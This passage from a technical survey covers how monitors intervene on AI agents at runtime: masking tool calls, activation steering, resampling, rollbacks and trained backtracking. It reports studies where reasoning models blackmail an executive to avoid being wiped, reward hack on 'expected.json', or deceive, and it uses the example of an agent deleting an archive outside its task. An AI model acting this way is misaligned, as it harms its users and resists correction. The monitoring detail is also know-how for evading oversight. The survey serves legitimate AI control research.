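Tool names are another example. If the agent has separate tools for clearing the cache, deleting a folder and asking the user a question, a monitor can mask the deletion tool's name after an alarm. The agent then cannot call that tool, because the application recognises only its exact name. If the agent instead has a single tool that runs any shell command, restricting the tool's name doesn't help. The monitor would have to restrict the command itself, perhaps to one that clears the cache at a known path, and would then be writing most of the command.

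Even with a complete list, forcing a choice may be the wrong response. Suppose the agent gives the deletion tool a 99% chance and the two permitted tools 1% between them. A mask will produce a valid call, but one the agent was very unlikely to make, possibly with arguments meant for the archive. The monitor can read this 1% from the logits before it applies the mask. Reddy and colleagues use the same quantity to choose among several drafts. They did not test it as an alarm, but a very low value would be a good reason to block the call and explain the problem instead.

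## Steering the model's internal activations

Steering acts earlier than a mask, on the activations from which the model computes its next token. The aim is to make the deletion less likely however the agent might word it. While the model processes a token, a small program adds a vector to the activation at one or more layers, and the later layers work from the altered activation:

h′(l, p) = h(l, p) + α(l, p) · v(l)

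Here h(l, p) is the original activation at layer l for the token at position p, v(l) is the steering vector, and α(l, p) is the strength. A positive strength increases the behaviour the vector represents, and a negative one reduces it. The method assumes that a behaviour such as caution corresponds roughly to a single direction in the model's activation space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

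### From contrasting examples to a vector

The usual way to find a direction is to run examples with and without the behaviour through the model, average the activations in each group, and subtract the average without the behaviour from the average with it. For the disk example, a developer could compare runs in which the agent asks before touching files outside its task with runs in which it doesn't ask. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in the runs where it asks and (1, 1) in the others. The steering vector would be (2, 0), and adding it at a strength of 0.5 would change an activation of (1, 4) to (2, 4).

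The vector picks up every consistent difference between the groups, intended or not. If the careful runs also contained more apologies, steering would probably make the agent apologise more. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) limited this problem in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* by using pairs of system prompts that differed only in their closing instruction. One instruction told the model to report a past failure truthfully, and the other told it to deflect questions about the failure. The model answered under both prompts, so all the examples were in its own words. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations and steered along the classifier's direction, which was close to the difference between the groups' average activations.

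The best layer to steer depends on the model and the behaviour. On Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, Herbster and colleagues got the best results for honesty around layer 26 and for compassion at layer 29. When they steered towards compassion at a high fixed strength, coherence dropped sharply if they steered beyond layer 30.

The program can steer every token, including the user's, or only those the model generates. A monitor that intervenes partway through a run would normally steer only new tokens, because steering earlier ones requires reprocessing the context.

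As with a logit bias, increasing the steering strength can make the results worse. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Most behaviours grew more pronounced at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

### Adapting the strength to the activation

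A fixed strength moves every activation by the same amount, including those that need no correction. An earlier method called MERA uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to decide when to steer and how far. One version sets the strength to

α = max(0, (λ − v·h) / ‖v‖²),

where v·h measures how far the activation already lies along the vector and λ is a threshold. Above the threshold, the strength is zero. Below it, the formula gives exactly enough steering to reach the threshold.

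Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set an upper limit instead. Their method, IDS, records activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour and reduces them to a few dimensions. It then measures how far a new activation is from these examples, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a gap as larger in directions where the examples vary little. For each token, IDS chooses

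the largest α for which distance(h + αv) ≤ ε,

where ε is the distance within which 95% of the examples fall. The condition is a quadratic inequality in α, so IDS can solve it directly instead of trying different strengths. If no strength brings the activation within the limit, IDS uses the one that brings it closest. It steers only at layers where the vector separates the two groups of examples well.

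Herbster and colleagues steer a token's activation only when it falls on the wrong side of the boundary their classifier learned. One method, steer-to-target, moves the activation to a set point on the right side. The other, mirroring, reflects it across the boundary, so an activation that is just over the boundary moves only a little.

Suppose the desired examples average 10 along a vector of length 1, with a standard deviation of 2, and the boundary is at 7. The table shows where each method would move two activations.

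| Method | Starting at 3 | Starting at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength of 5 | 8 | 17 |
| MERA, threshold at 7 | 7 | 12 |
| IDS | about 14 | about 14 |
| Steer-to-target, aiming for the average | 10 | 12 |
| Mirroring | 11 | 12 |

The fixed strength pushes the second activation, which was already fine, far outside the examples. IDS prevents that, but it moves both activations to the far edge of the desired range. IDS only controls how far to steer, so a monitor would still have to switch it on.

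Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, using open-ended questions about three behaviours. A score of 1 meant steering repaired every failing answer, and −1 meant it ruined every good one. Averaged over models and behaviours, IDS scored 0.54, steering at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.32, and MERA scored 0.18. Each score combines repaired and ruined answers, so it does not give a separate rate for either.

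The advantage of IDS over a fixed strength depended on the behaviour. On refusal, IDS averaged 0.86 and the fixed strength 0.84. On a preference for short-term rewards, IDS scored 0.52 and the fixed strength 0.05. However, IDS steered about four times as hard on that behaviour in the one model for which Vogels and colleagues give average strengths. They tried only two fixed strengths, 1 and 1.5, so a higher one might have closed part of the gap.

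MERA scored low partly because some of its output was incoherent. In one case, Gemma-2-2B began an answer normally, then repeated "here" over and over. But Vogels and colleagues had set MERA's threshold using a spam-filtering task, and its developers had designed it mainly for classification rather than long answers. Average perplexity was 4.7 with IDS, 4.3 with the fixed strength and 7.7 with MERA. IDS's low perplexity rules out some kinds of collapse, but repetition doesn't always raise perplexity.

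Herbster and colleagues came closer to how a monitor would work, because they steered models that were already misbehaving. A malicious system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive. At the best layers, fixed steering and the two switched methods all restored honesty to about 62–77 out of 100 and compassion to about 71–78, with coherence between 87 and 95. The methods differed mainly in their side effects. Fixed steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself more over conversations of 5 to 10 turns. Mirroring preserved ability best and caused the least repetition.

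The switch can also raise false alarms. Steer-to-target reduced Llama's general ability when the target was honesty, because the activations of neutral tokens in ordinary questions lay near or below the boundary. The method therefore steered text unrelated to lying. A switch that operates on every token can make many such errors in one answer, even if the monitor would rarely raise a false alarm about the answer as a whole.

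The honesty vector also worked in settings it wasn't trained for. In Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with steer-to-target and to 80% with mirroring. The vector also corrected a version of the model that further training had made less honest, so a developer may not need a new vector every time the weights change.

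### Steering compared with prompting

A monitor that can steer activations can also send a reminder, which is much simpler. Macocco and colleagues compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. ITI takes its steering direction from a classifier, CAA uses the difference between average activations, and Linear AcT learns to rescale and shift the activations. They tested two versions of each of their four models, a base version that only continues text and an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow requests. The instruction-tuned results matter more here because agents need to follow instructions.

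One task was to bring a concept, such as carrots or teachers, into responses to general prompts. On base models, steering made the responses less fluent whenever it added the concept. One steered model kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Prompting and fine-tuning base models were both better at adding the concept and produced more fluent responses.

On instruction-tuned models, steered text was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text. Its concept ratings were barely higher, and its fluency stayed near the maximum rating of 2 only because steering had so little effect. Larger models were also harder to steer. Macocco and colleagues suggest that this may be because larger models have stronger biases.

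The ranking reversed when the task was to remove toxicity. The models received prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Steering also depended less on the type of model in this task, since it usually reduced toxicity at least slightly even in instruction-tuned models.

This reversal is encouraging because a monitor usually has to stop a behaviour rather than add a topic. But toxicity is a general property of text, whereas deleting the archive is wrong only because of what the user asked for. A vector for caution could also make the agent less likely to clear the cache. Toxicity was also the only behaviour that Macocco and colleagues tried to remove. Their prompts were simple, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

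Bas and Novak compared steering and prompting on a wider range of targets. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each response from Llama 3.1 8B showed the target behaviour.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

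Steering matched prompting for general dispositions but did much worse when the target required specific knowledge. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's manner but cannot supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. By the same reasoning, a reminder can tell the agent that the user asked only for the cache to be cleared, while a vector could only make the agent more inclined to check.

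Steering also damaged the responses much more than prompting did. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages may overstate the damage from careful steering, because they cover all trials, including those at strengths where coherence approached zero. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, and in their misalignment tests they made the model more deceptive, whereas a monitor would be used to make it less so.

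### Steering methods that match or beat prompts

Steering does much better when developers train it to produce the desired output instead of just subtracting averages. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring how a prompt changes a model's activations. They ran the same response through the model with and without an instruction and compared the activations at each token. The instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, so they developed a method whose strength varies in a similar way:

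h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Here w and b determine how much steering each activation gets, and α sets the overall strength. In the most faithful version, v, w and b were trained to reproduce the activations of prompted responses, using only responses in which the prompt had worked.

They tested the method on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and adjusted the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. The table shows how strongly the responses expressed the traits, on a scale from 0 to 100.

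| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained, one layer, fixed strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained, one layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained, all layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained, all layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

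Varying the strength by token helped when steering used one layer but made little difference when it used every layer. Most of the improvement over the simple vector came from training and from steering more layers.

The method did not consistently beat prompting on instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of them with the best steering method and 85.7% with prompting. Some of these instructions specified details, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "use sections" cannot express. Combining steering with prompting worked best. When Heyman and Vandeputte added one-layer steering to the prompt, accuracy on four models rose from 62–86% to 83–93%, while coherence fell by up to 6 points.

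Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, go further and replace the vector with a neural network that reads a description of the desired concept. Their method, FLAS, moves the activation in three steps and recalculates the direction at each one:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/3) · u(h(k), t(k), c)

Here c is the description, t(k) marks how far the process has gone, u is the direction the network computes, and T sets the total strength. FLAS was trained on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and tested on concepts left out of training. The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for the concept's presence, instruction following and fluency, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

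| Model | FLAS | Prompting | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.015 | 0.762 | 0.178 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.113 | 1.091 | 0.322 |

The difference between averages was scored only on concepts for which researchers had built a vector, so the comparison is not exact. FLAS clearly beat prompting on the smaller model. Its lead of 0.022 on the larger model is weak evidence of a real difference, since the 95% confidence interval for FLAS on the smaller model was about ±0.05. FLAS also stayed fluent across a range of steering strengths, whereas simpler methods broke down as the strength rose.

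FLAS could suit a monitor because the monitor could write the description after seeing the problem. But the tests covered concepts in text, not decisions about tools, so a description such as "asks before deleting files outside the task" might not work as well. FLAS also requires training a network for each model. This network has 98 million parameters for the smaller Gemma and 255 million for the larger.

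### Why the results differ

Across the studies, simple vectors work poorly for adding topics to the text of instruction-tuned models. In AxBench, the difference between averages scored very low on instruction-tuned Gemma models, which fits what Macocco and colleagues found. FLAS did well on the same Gemma models, so the poor scores are due at least partly to the simple methods rather than to instruction tuning itself.

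The strong effects that Herbster and colleagues got from a single direction on an instruction-tuned model are harder to explain. They steered towards honesty and compassion, which are general dispositions like the personality traits that worked well for Bas and Novak. They also searched for the best layer and built the vector from the model's own responses, whereas Macocco and colleagues used sentences about each concept written by a different model, Mistral. Herbster and colleagues credit the quality of their examples and their choice of layer, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

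Their result also does not show that steering is better than prompting, because they compared steering only with unsteered responses to honest and malicious system prompts, and not with a corrective message added to the malicious prompt. The strongest evidence that steering can compete with prompting comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who compared the two at equal coherence, and from Jin and colleagues. Both studies used trained methods, so a developer who makes a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another should not expect similar results.

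### Side effects on other behaviours

A steered agent can write fluently and still change its behaviour in unintended ways. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such changes across 67 behaviours on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first found the range of steering strengths at which the text showed no obvious breakdown. They then steered each behaviour at five strengths within that range, and a separate model rated every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured each side effect as the slope of a behaviour's rating against steering strength.

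Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. Random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the activations in general.

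Some of the largest effects on Gemma-3-4B would matter for an agent:

| Steering towards | Behaviour affected | Change over the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanations of policy | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Tighter security | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Minimal answers | Initiative | −0.90 |

In the disk example, too much initiative put the archive at risk. A monitor that steered the agent towards security could make this worse. The full range runs from steering away from a behaviour to steering towards it, so steering in only one direction would have roughly half the effect. The ratings also come from chat responses, and initiative in a chat may not predict what an agent does with its tools.

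Developers sometimes use cosine similarity to check a steering vector for side effects on other behaviours, such as refusal, but Ong and colleagues found that it predicted them poorly. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so developers take a value near 0 to mean that steering with one vector will leave the other behaviour alone. In the study, similarity to the refusal vector did not predict the effect on refusal. Across all behaviours, even the best version of the measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

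Part of the problem is that side effects can depend on which of two traits is steered, while cosine similarity is the same either way. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18 to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. No symmetric measure can predict both effects in such a pair, because it gives the same value for each.

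Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast that needs only ordinary, unsteered text. It multiplies the steering vector v by a matrix W, which estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later. It then compares the result with a probe r that recognises the other behaviour:

forecast = (Wv)·r

Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It made these errors even though the test included only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The method can therefore help a developer decide what to test first, but it cannot replace the tests. It also predicted the size of an effect less accurately than an estimate based on which behaviours steering tends to change most, but that estimate requires the full set of measurements,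 which took about 128,000 responses per model.

Prompts can have side effects too, so they need testing before steering's side effects count as a reason to prefer them. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 12 style features that developers commonly request in prompts and found that requesting them had side effects. For example, asking an agent to be concise can make it seem less expert.

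### Testing a vector before using it on demand

None of these experiments tested steering triggered by a separate monitor's alarm while an agent was using tools on a user's task, so a developer would have to test that directly. One way is to save each run when the alarm is raised and continue it several times from that point, with no correction, with a reminder, with the steering vector, and with a random vector of the same length. If the archive survives as often with the random vector as with the steering vector, the agent may be too disrupted to delete anything.

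The saved runs should include false alarms, in which the agent was about to do the right thing, because the test cannot measure the disruption rate without them. If steering makes the agent too cautious to clear the cache, the run should count as a failure, even if the agent's explanation is fluent and careful.

The developer also has to choose the layer and strength using runs that are not part of the final test, and repeat the search for each model. Ong and colleagues scale their strengths to the typical size of each model's activations, but the limits still ranged from 0.008 to 0.06 on Gemma-3-4B and from 0.3 to 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the behaviour. A setting that works on one model could therefore do nothing on another or ruin its text.

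On-demand steering also needs a rule for when to stop. If the monitor steers for only a few tokens, the agent may return to the archive afterwards, since models can sometimes recover from steering or notice it. If the monitor steers until the task ends, the side effects have longer to build up. The test should try several durations, follow each run to the end, and check behaviours that matter for the task, such as initiative, refusal and honest reporting of what the agent did.

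The test should also include steering and prompting together, a combination that beat prompting alone on format instructions. In the disk example, the reminder would tell the agent that the archive is outside the task, and the vector would make it more inclined to ask before acting. Before steering, the monitor could also return the agent to an earlier point, so that it does not continue from its own argument for deleting the files.

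## Discarding output and sampling again

After the agent in the disk example writes "The files look old, so I can delete them", that sentence stays in its context and affects everything it writes next. A monitor can have the program that runs the model remove the sentence and sample a new one. The new sentence is on-policy, but the agent gets no hint of what went wrong, so it may well make the same mistake again.

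### How many attempts it takes

The simplest version is rejection sampling. The model writes a whole draft, the monitor accepts or rejects it, and the process repeats until the monitor accepts a draft or the attempts run out. If the monitor accepts each draft with probability a, and the drafts are independent, then

average number of attempts = 1/a

chance that N attempts all fail = (1 − a)^N

If the monitor accepts half of all drafts, resampling takes two attempts on average, and five in a row fail about 3% of the time. If it accepts one draft in twenty, resampling takes 20 attempts on average, and five in a row fail 77% of the time. The temperature also has to be above zero, because at zero the model always picks the most likely token and would write the same draft again.

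Unlike a mask, rejection sampling preserves the relative probabilities of the acceptable drafts. In the earlier example with two permitted commands, the model wrote "ask user" 20% of the time and "clear cache" 8% of the time, and a mask raised "clear cache" to 80%. Rejection sampling accepts 28% of the drafts, of which 71% are "ask user" and 29% are "clear cache". The ideal logit correction is meant to produce the same split, but rejection sampling needs 3.6 attempts on average to get an acceptable draft.

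### When the monitor makes mistakes

Suppose that 90% of drafts are bad, and that the monitor accepts 10% of the bad ones and rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it accepts 90 of the 900 bad ones and 95 of the 100 good ones. So 90 of the 185 accepted drafts, or 49%, are bad, even though the monitor classifies about nine drafts in ten correctly.

More attempts do not improve this ratio. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a good draft within N attempts:

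(g/a) · (1 − (1 − a)^N)

Here g is the chance that a draft is both good and accepted. In the example, g is 0.095 and a is 0.185, so the chance of success cannot exceed g/a, which is 51%.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a good draft | Ends with a bad draft | No draft accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 23.6% | 22.3% | 54.1% |
| 10 | 44.7% | 42.4% | 12.9% |
| 20 | 50.5% | 47.8% | 1.7% |

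If the application blocks the output when the attempts run out, allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the share of runs that end badly from 9% to 42%. A monitor meant mainly to prevent harm should therefore allow few retries. Catching more bad drafts also helps it much more than reducing false rejections. With no false rejections, 47% of accepted drafts would still be bad, but if the monitor missed only 1% of bad drafts, that share would fall to 9%.

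Assuming that drafts are independent is usually too optimistic, because a task that produces one bad draft tends to produce more. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. With the measured solve rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

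Repeated failure is therefore informative. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models it with easy and hard tasks. If r is the chance that a draft is good, c the share of good drafts the monitor accepts and s the share of bad drafts it rejects, then

chance of rejection = (1 − c) · r + s · (1 − r)

Suppose the same monitor handles easy and hard tasks in equal numbers, and 90% of drafts are good on easy tasks but only 10% on hard ones. The monitor rejects 13.5% of drafts on easy tasks and 81.5% on hard ones, so after two rejections in a row, there is a 97% chance that the task is hard. A draft accepted on the first try has about a 10% chance of being bad, but one accepted after two rejections has a 43% chance. The monitor's approval is therefore less reliable after two or three rejections, and it may do better to explain the problem to the agent or ask the user.

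Checking each draft several times helps less than one might expect because checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Whenever a majority vote multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, it lowers the highest achievable share of good drafts among those accepted. Voting among real judges lowered this share on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

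### Going back only part of the way

Discarding a whole draft also throws away the parts that were fine. In a rollback, the program deletes only the most recent tokens and their entries in the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each processed token so that the model does not have to recompute them. This returns the model to the state it was in before it wrote those tokens.

Redrawing single sentences can take far less sampling than redrawing whole replies. Suppose a reply has ten sentences, and each has an independent 20% chance of being bad. Only 11% of replies will have no bad sentences, so a monitor that checks only at the end needs 9.3 drafts on average, or 93 sentences. A monitor that checks every sentence and redraws only the bad ones needs 12.5 sentences on average, provided it can detect a bad sentence as soon as the model finishes it.

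But a short rollback can distort the model's choices in the same way as a mask. If the monitor accepts "clear" and then redraws only the word after it, the agent will again write "clear cache" 80% of the time, because it can no longer choose "ask".

The monitor must also decide how far back to go. If it removes the delete command but keeps the argument that the files look old, the agent will probably write another delete command. Returning to the point before the agent noticed the archive removes the argument, but also any useful work done since then. A reasonable compromise is to go back a short way at first and further after each failure, as Once-More does. A rollback removes only text, so it cannot restore an archive that the agent has already deleted.

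### Retracting text before the user sees it

A chat service usually displays text while the model is still writing, so a rollback could make words disappear from the user's screen. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a hidden buffer. The service holds back the latest b tokens and shows the user only what came before them. A guard model reads everything written so far, including the buffer. If it classifies the text as unsafe, the program empties the buffer, trims the KV cache by b tokens and has the model fill the buffer again. This repeats until the guard classifies the text as safe or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

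In their main tests, Hu and colleagues used a buffer of 40 tokens and ran the guard after every 20 new tokens. The guard therefore has to recognise a problem within about 20 tokens of its start, or the first harmful words may reach the user before the next check.

Users wait for the model to generate 40 tokens before they see the first word, and for another 40 each time it refills the buffer. At 50 tokens per second, three refills add 2.4 seconds. A longer buffer gives the guard more text to judge but delays every reply, including harmless ones. Hu and colleagues still found that a longer buffer was a better use of waiting time than more retries, whose benefit soon levelled off. Plain resampling only reduced harmful replies from 12.3% to 10.1%.

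Running a full language model as the guard every 20 tokens is also slow. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a replacement that classifies each token as it arrives, and tests it in the same loop with a 40-token buffer and up to five retries. An agent's tool calls don't need this buffer because the application already holds them for checking.

### Two experiments on resampled reasoning

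A monitor can also resample individual sentences in a model's reasoning. Two experiments on this seem to contradict each other. Resampling worked far better than inserting prepared text in one experiment, but in the other it had no effect and inserted text worked.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that the chief technology officer will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. Macar and colleagues generated 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

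They then tried to prevent the blackmail by adding a sentence that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise made the model reconsider. Some were handwritten, such as "But wait, is this really the right approach?" Others came from a different model, or from the same model in a different run. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning, judged by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning).

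The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences changed it much more, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely. Macar and colleagues found similar results in a whistleblowing scenario, and when they chose the positions at random instead of picking those that mattered most.

A separate experiment also tested DeepSeek R1 in a blackmail scenario, but its version of resampling only removed phrases. When the model wrote a word such as "leverage" or "pressure", the program went back to just before the word and resampled up to ten times until it no longer appeared. Another condition replaced the word with prepared text. A third inserted the same prepared text at random points, roughly once every tenth of the chain of thought.

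The experimenters varied how many times the program could intervene in each run and measured how often the final behaviour was the desired one. Resampling did not help, however many interventions they allowed. Random insertion worked best on blackmail. They also tested reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored. The triggers for these tests were phrases such as "cheat" and "expected.json". Replacing the phrase with prepared text worked best on reward hacking, and resampling again did not help.

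| | *Thought Branches* | Phrase-removal experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling continued until | a sentence had the wanted meaning | a listed phrase was gone |
| Prepared text | one sentence at a time | often several insertions in a run |
| Effect of resampling | large, up to a 100% reduction in blackmail | none |
| Effect of prepared text | near zero | best method, with random placement for blackmail and targeted placement for reward hacking |

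### Why resampling worked in only one of them

The most likely reason is that selecting sentences for their meaning is a much stronger intervention than removing a phrase. The model can still express the idea without the phrase, just as it can when a word is masked, but a sentence selected because it expresses doubt puts a reason to stop in the context.

Most removals in the phrase-removal experiment took only one or two attempts, which supports this, because it means the model was already quite likely to continue without the phrase. A filter that accepts half of all continuations cannot change the outcome much. If 90% of continuations lead to blackmail, then 80% of the accepted half still do, even if every rejected one would have. Repeated filtering could have a larger effect, but only if it kept removing the continuations that led to blackmail. A filter that accepts one continuation in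 fifty can select a very different set.

Macar and colleagues also found direct evidence that removing a sentence once often doesn't keep its idea out of the rest of the reasoning. They counted how many times they had to resample before the idea stayed out. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, but removing them completely had a larger effect. A monitor therefore has to target the ideas that affect the decision and keep them from returning later in the reasoning.

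This explains why resampling failed in the phrase-removal experiment, but not why prepared text succeeded there and failed in *Thought Branches*. Repetition may explain that difference. In *Thought Branches*, handwritten sentences often did change what the model wrote next. Macar and colleagues examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion in the blackmail scenario:

| Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
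|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The model changed its plan almost as often after a handwritten sentence as after a resampled one, but only the resampled sentences had much effect on the final decision. If the influence of a handwritten sentence fades as the model continues reasoning, repeating the sentence would help. Neither experiment tested this directly, and the prepared texts also differed in wording.

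A change of plan is not always an improvement. After one handwritten question about whether its approach was right, the model stopped reasoning about the officer's passcode and considered exploiting his affair instead. This counted as a changed plan, so a monitor that judged its corrections by the next sentence would have recorded a success.

Random insertion had another advantage in the phrase-removal experiment, since it did not need to detect anything and usually used all its permitted interventions. The other two methods could act only when a listed phrase appeared. Targeted replacement did better than random insertion on reward hacking, where a phrase such as "expected.json" is a fairly specific sign of trouble. So a good detector probably helps, but matching words like "leverage" is a poor way to detect problems.

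It is less clear why the resampled sentences in *Thought Branches* had more lasting effects than handwritten ones. In conference slides for the paper, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction, and that the model then ignores or overwrites the text. But likelihood alone does not seem to be enough, since sentences chosen by an agent that could see the model's log-probabilities were still less effective than resampled ones. The resampled sentences may also have been more specific. One read "However, that's speculative", in response to a particular idea about the passcode, while many handwritten ones would have fitted almost anywhere.

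The advantage of resampling may also depend on the task. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan 64.7% of the time and resampled ones 55.1%. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

For a monitor, the results favour sampling several continuations and choosing one that contains the needed idea. In the disk example, the monitor could look for a sentence that mentions what the user asked for. If 5% of the agent's continuations contain such a sentence, a set of 20 will include at least one of them 64% of the time. At 20 tokens each, that means generating 400 tokens to correct one sentence. Macar and colleagues consider their procedure too computationally demanding for real-time monitoring at present. They started only from runs that ended in blackmail, so their results don't show how often resampling would spoil a run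 that was going well.

### Models trained to retract their own text

In the methods so far, the program imposes the rollback. Developers can also train the model to retract its own text. Early versions used a reset token, which discards the whole reply. This works well when the reply should have been a refusal, but it wastes a lot of usable output when the only problem is one offensive comment in several pages of code.

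In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to make smaller corrections. The model writes a special backtrack token, repeats the harmful passage, writes a replace token and then writes a safe version. Each kind of violation has its own tokens, so an operator can make the model more or less likely to correct toxic language, for example, by changing one token's logit. In principle, an outside monitor with access to the logits could force the same token after an alarm.

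In tests with malicious prefills, which began with helpful text and ended with the start of a toxic passage, ordinary instruction-tuned models continued unsafely in 52 to 69% of cases. Models trained with BSAFE did so in 6 to 9%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) shortened the procedure. The model names the kind of violation and writes a token meaning "backtrack by X tokens", and the application deletes that many tokens from a small buffer before the user sees them. The model's KV cache stays as it was, so the model can still see what it retracted, whereas an imposed rollback leaves it no trace of the failed attempt. Seeing the retracted text may help the model avoid repeating the error, but the text could also continue to influence it.

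Training had two stages. Sel and colleagues first inserted harmful passages into safe answers, so that they knew exactly where each violation began and how the answer should continue. They then used reinforcement learning, with a language model as critic and these rewards:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply without backtracking | +1 |
| Left a violation in place | −1 |
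| Retracted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Retracted a violation and continued well | +1 |
| Retracted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

These rewards determine how sure the model should be before it retracts. If p is the chance that the text contains a violation, and corrections always succeed, retracting earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average and leaving the text alone earns (1 − p) − p. Retracting is better when p is above 43%. The rewards do little to discourage the initial violation, because a successful retraction earns as much as a reply that was safe throughout.

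On harmful requests from a set of real chats, attacks succeeded 24–28% of the time against ordinary instruction-tuned models. The first stage of training reduced this to 14–17%, and both stages together reduced it to 1–2%. In a separate test on the same requests, attacks succeeded 1% of the time against one fully trained model. When Sel and colleagues stopped it from producing backtrack tokens, the rate rose to 18%, not far below the ordinary model's 24%, so most of the protection came from retracting harmful text rather than avoiding it.

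The training had little effect on general ability, with scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics staying within 0.3 points of the original models'. It also worked when the critic was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, and attacks then succeeded 2 to 4% of the time. But each model took about 800 GPU hours to train, and these tests do not measure how often the models retracted harmless text in ordinary use.

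Trained backtracking needs no second model at runtime, but it relies on the model to recognise its own mistake. An agent that believes it may delete the archive has no reason to retract the delete command. A rollback imposed by a monitor does not depend on the agent's judgment, so a monitor would still be useful for errors the agent does not see.

### Steering after a rollback

If a model is likely to repeat its mistake, the monitor can change something before the next attempt. In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) roll back a single token and apply a steering vector. Their detector compares each token's activation at layer 16 with the previous token's. It raises an alarm if the two point in roughly opposite directions (a cosine similarity below −0.6) while the model is also uncertain about its next token.

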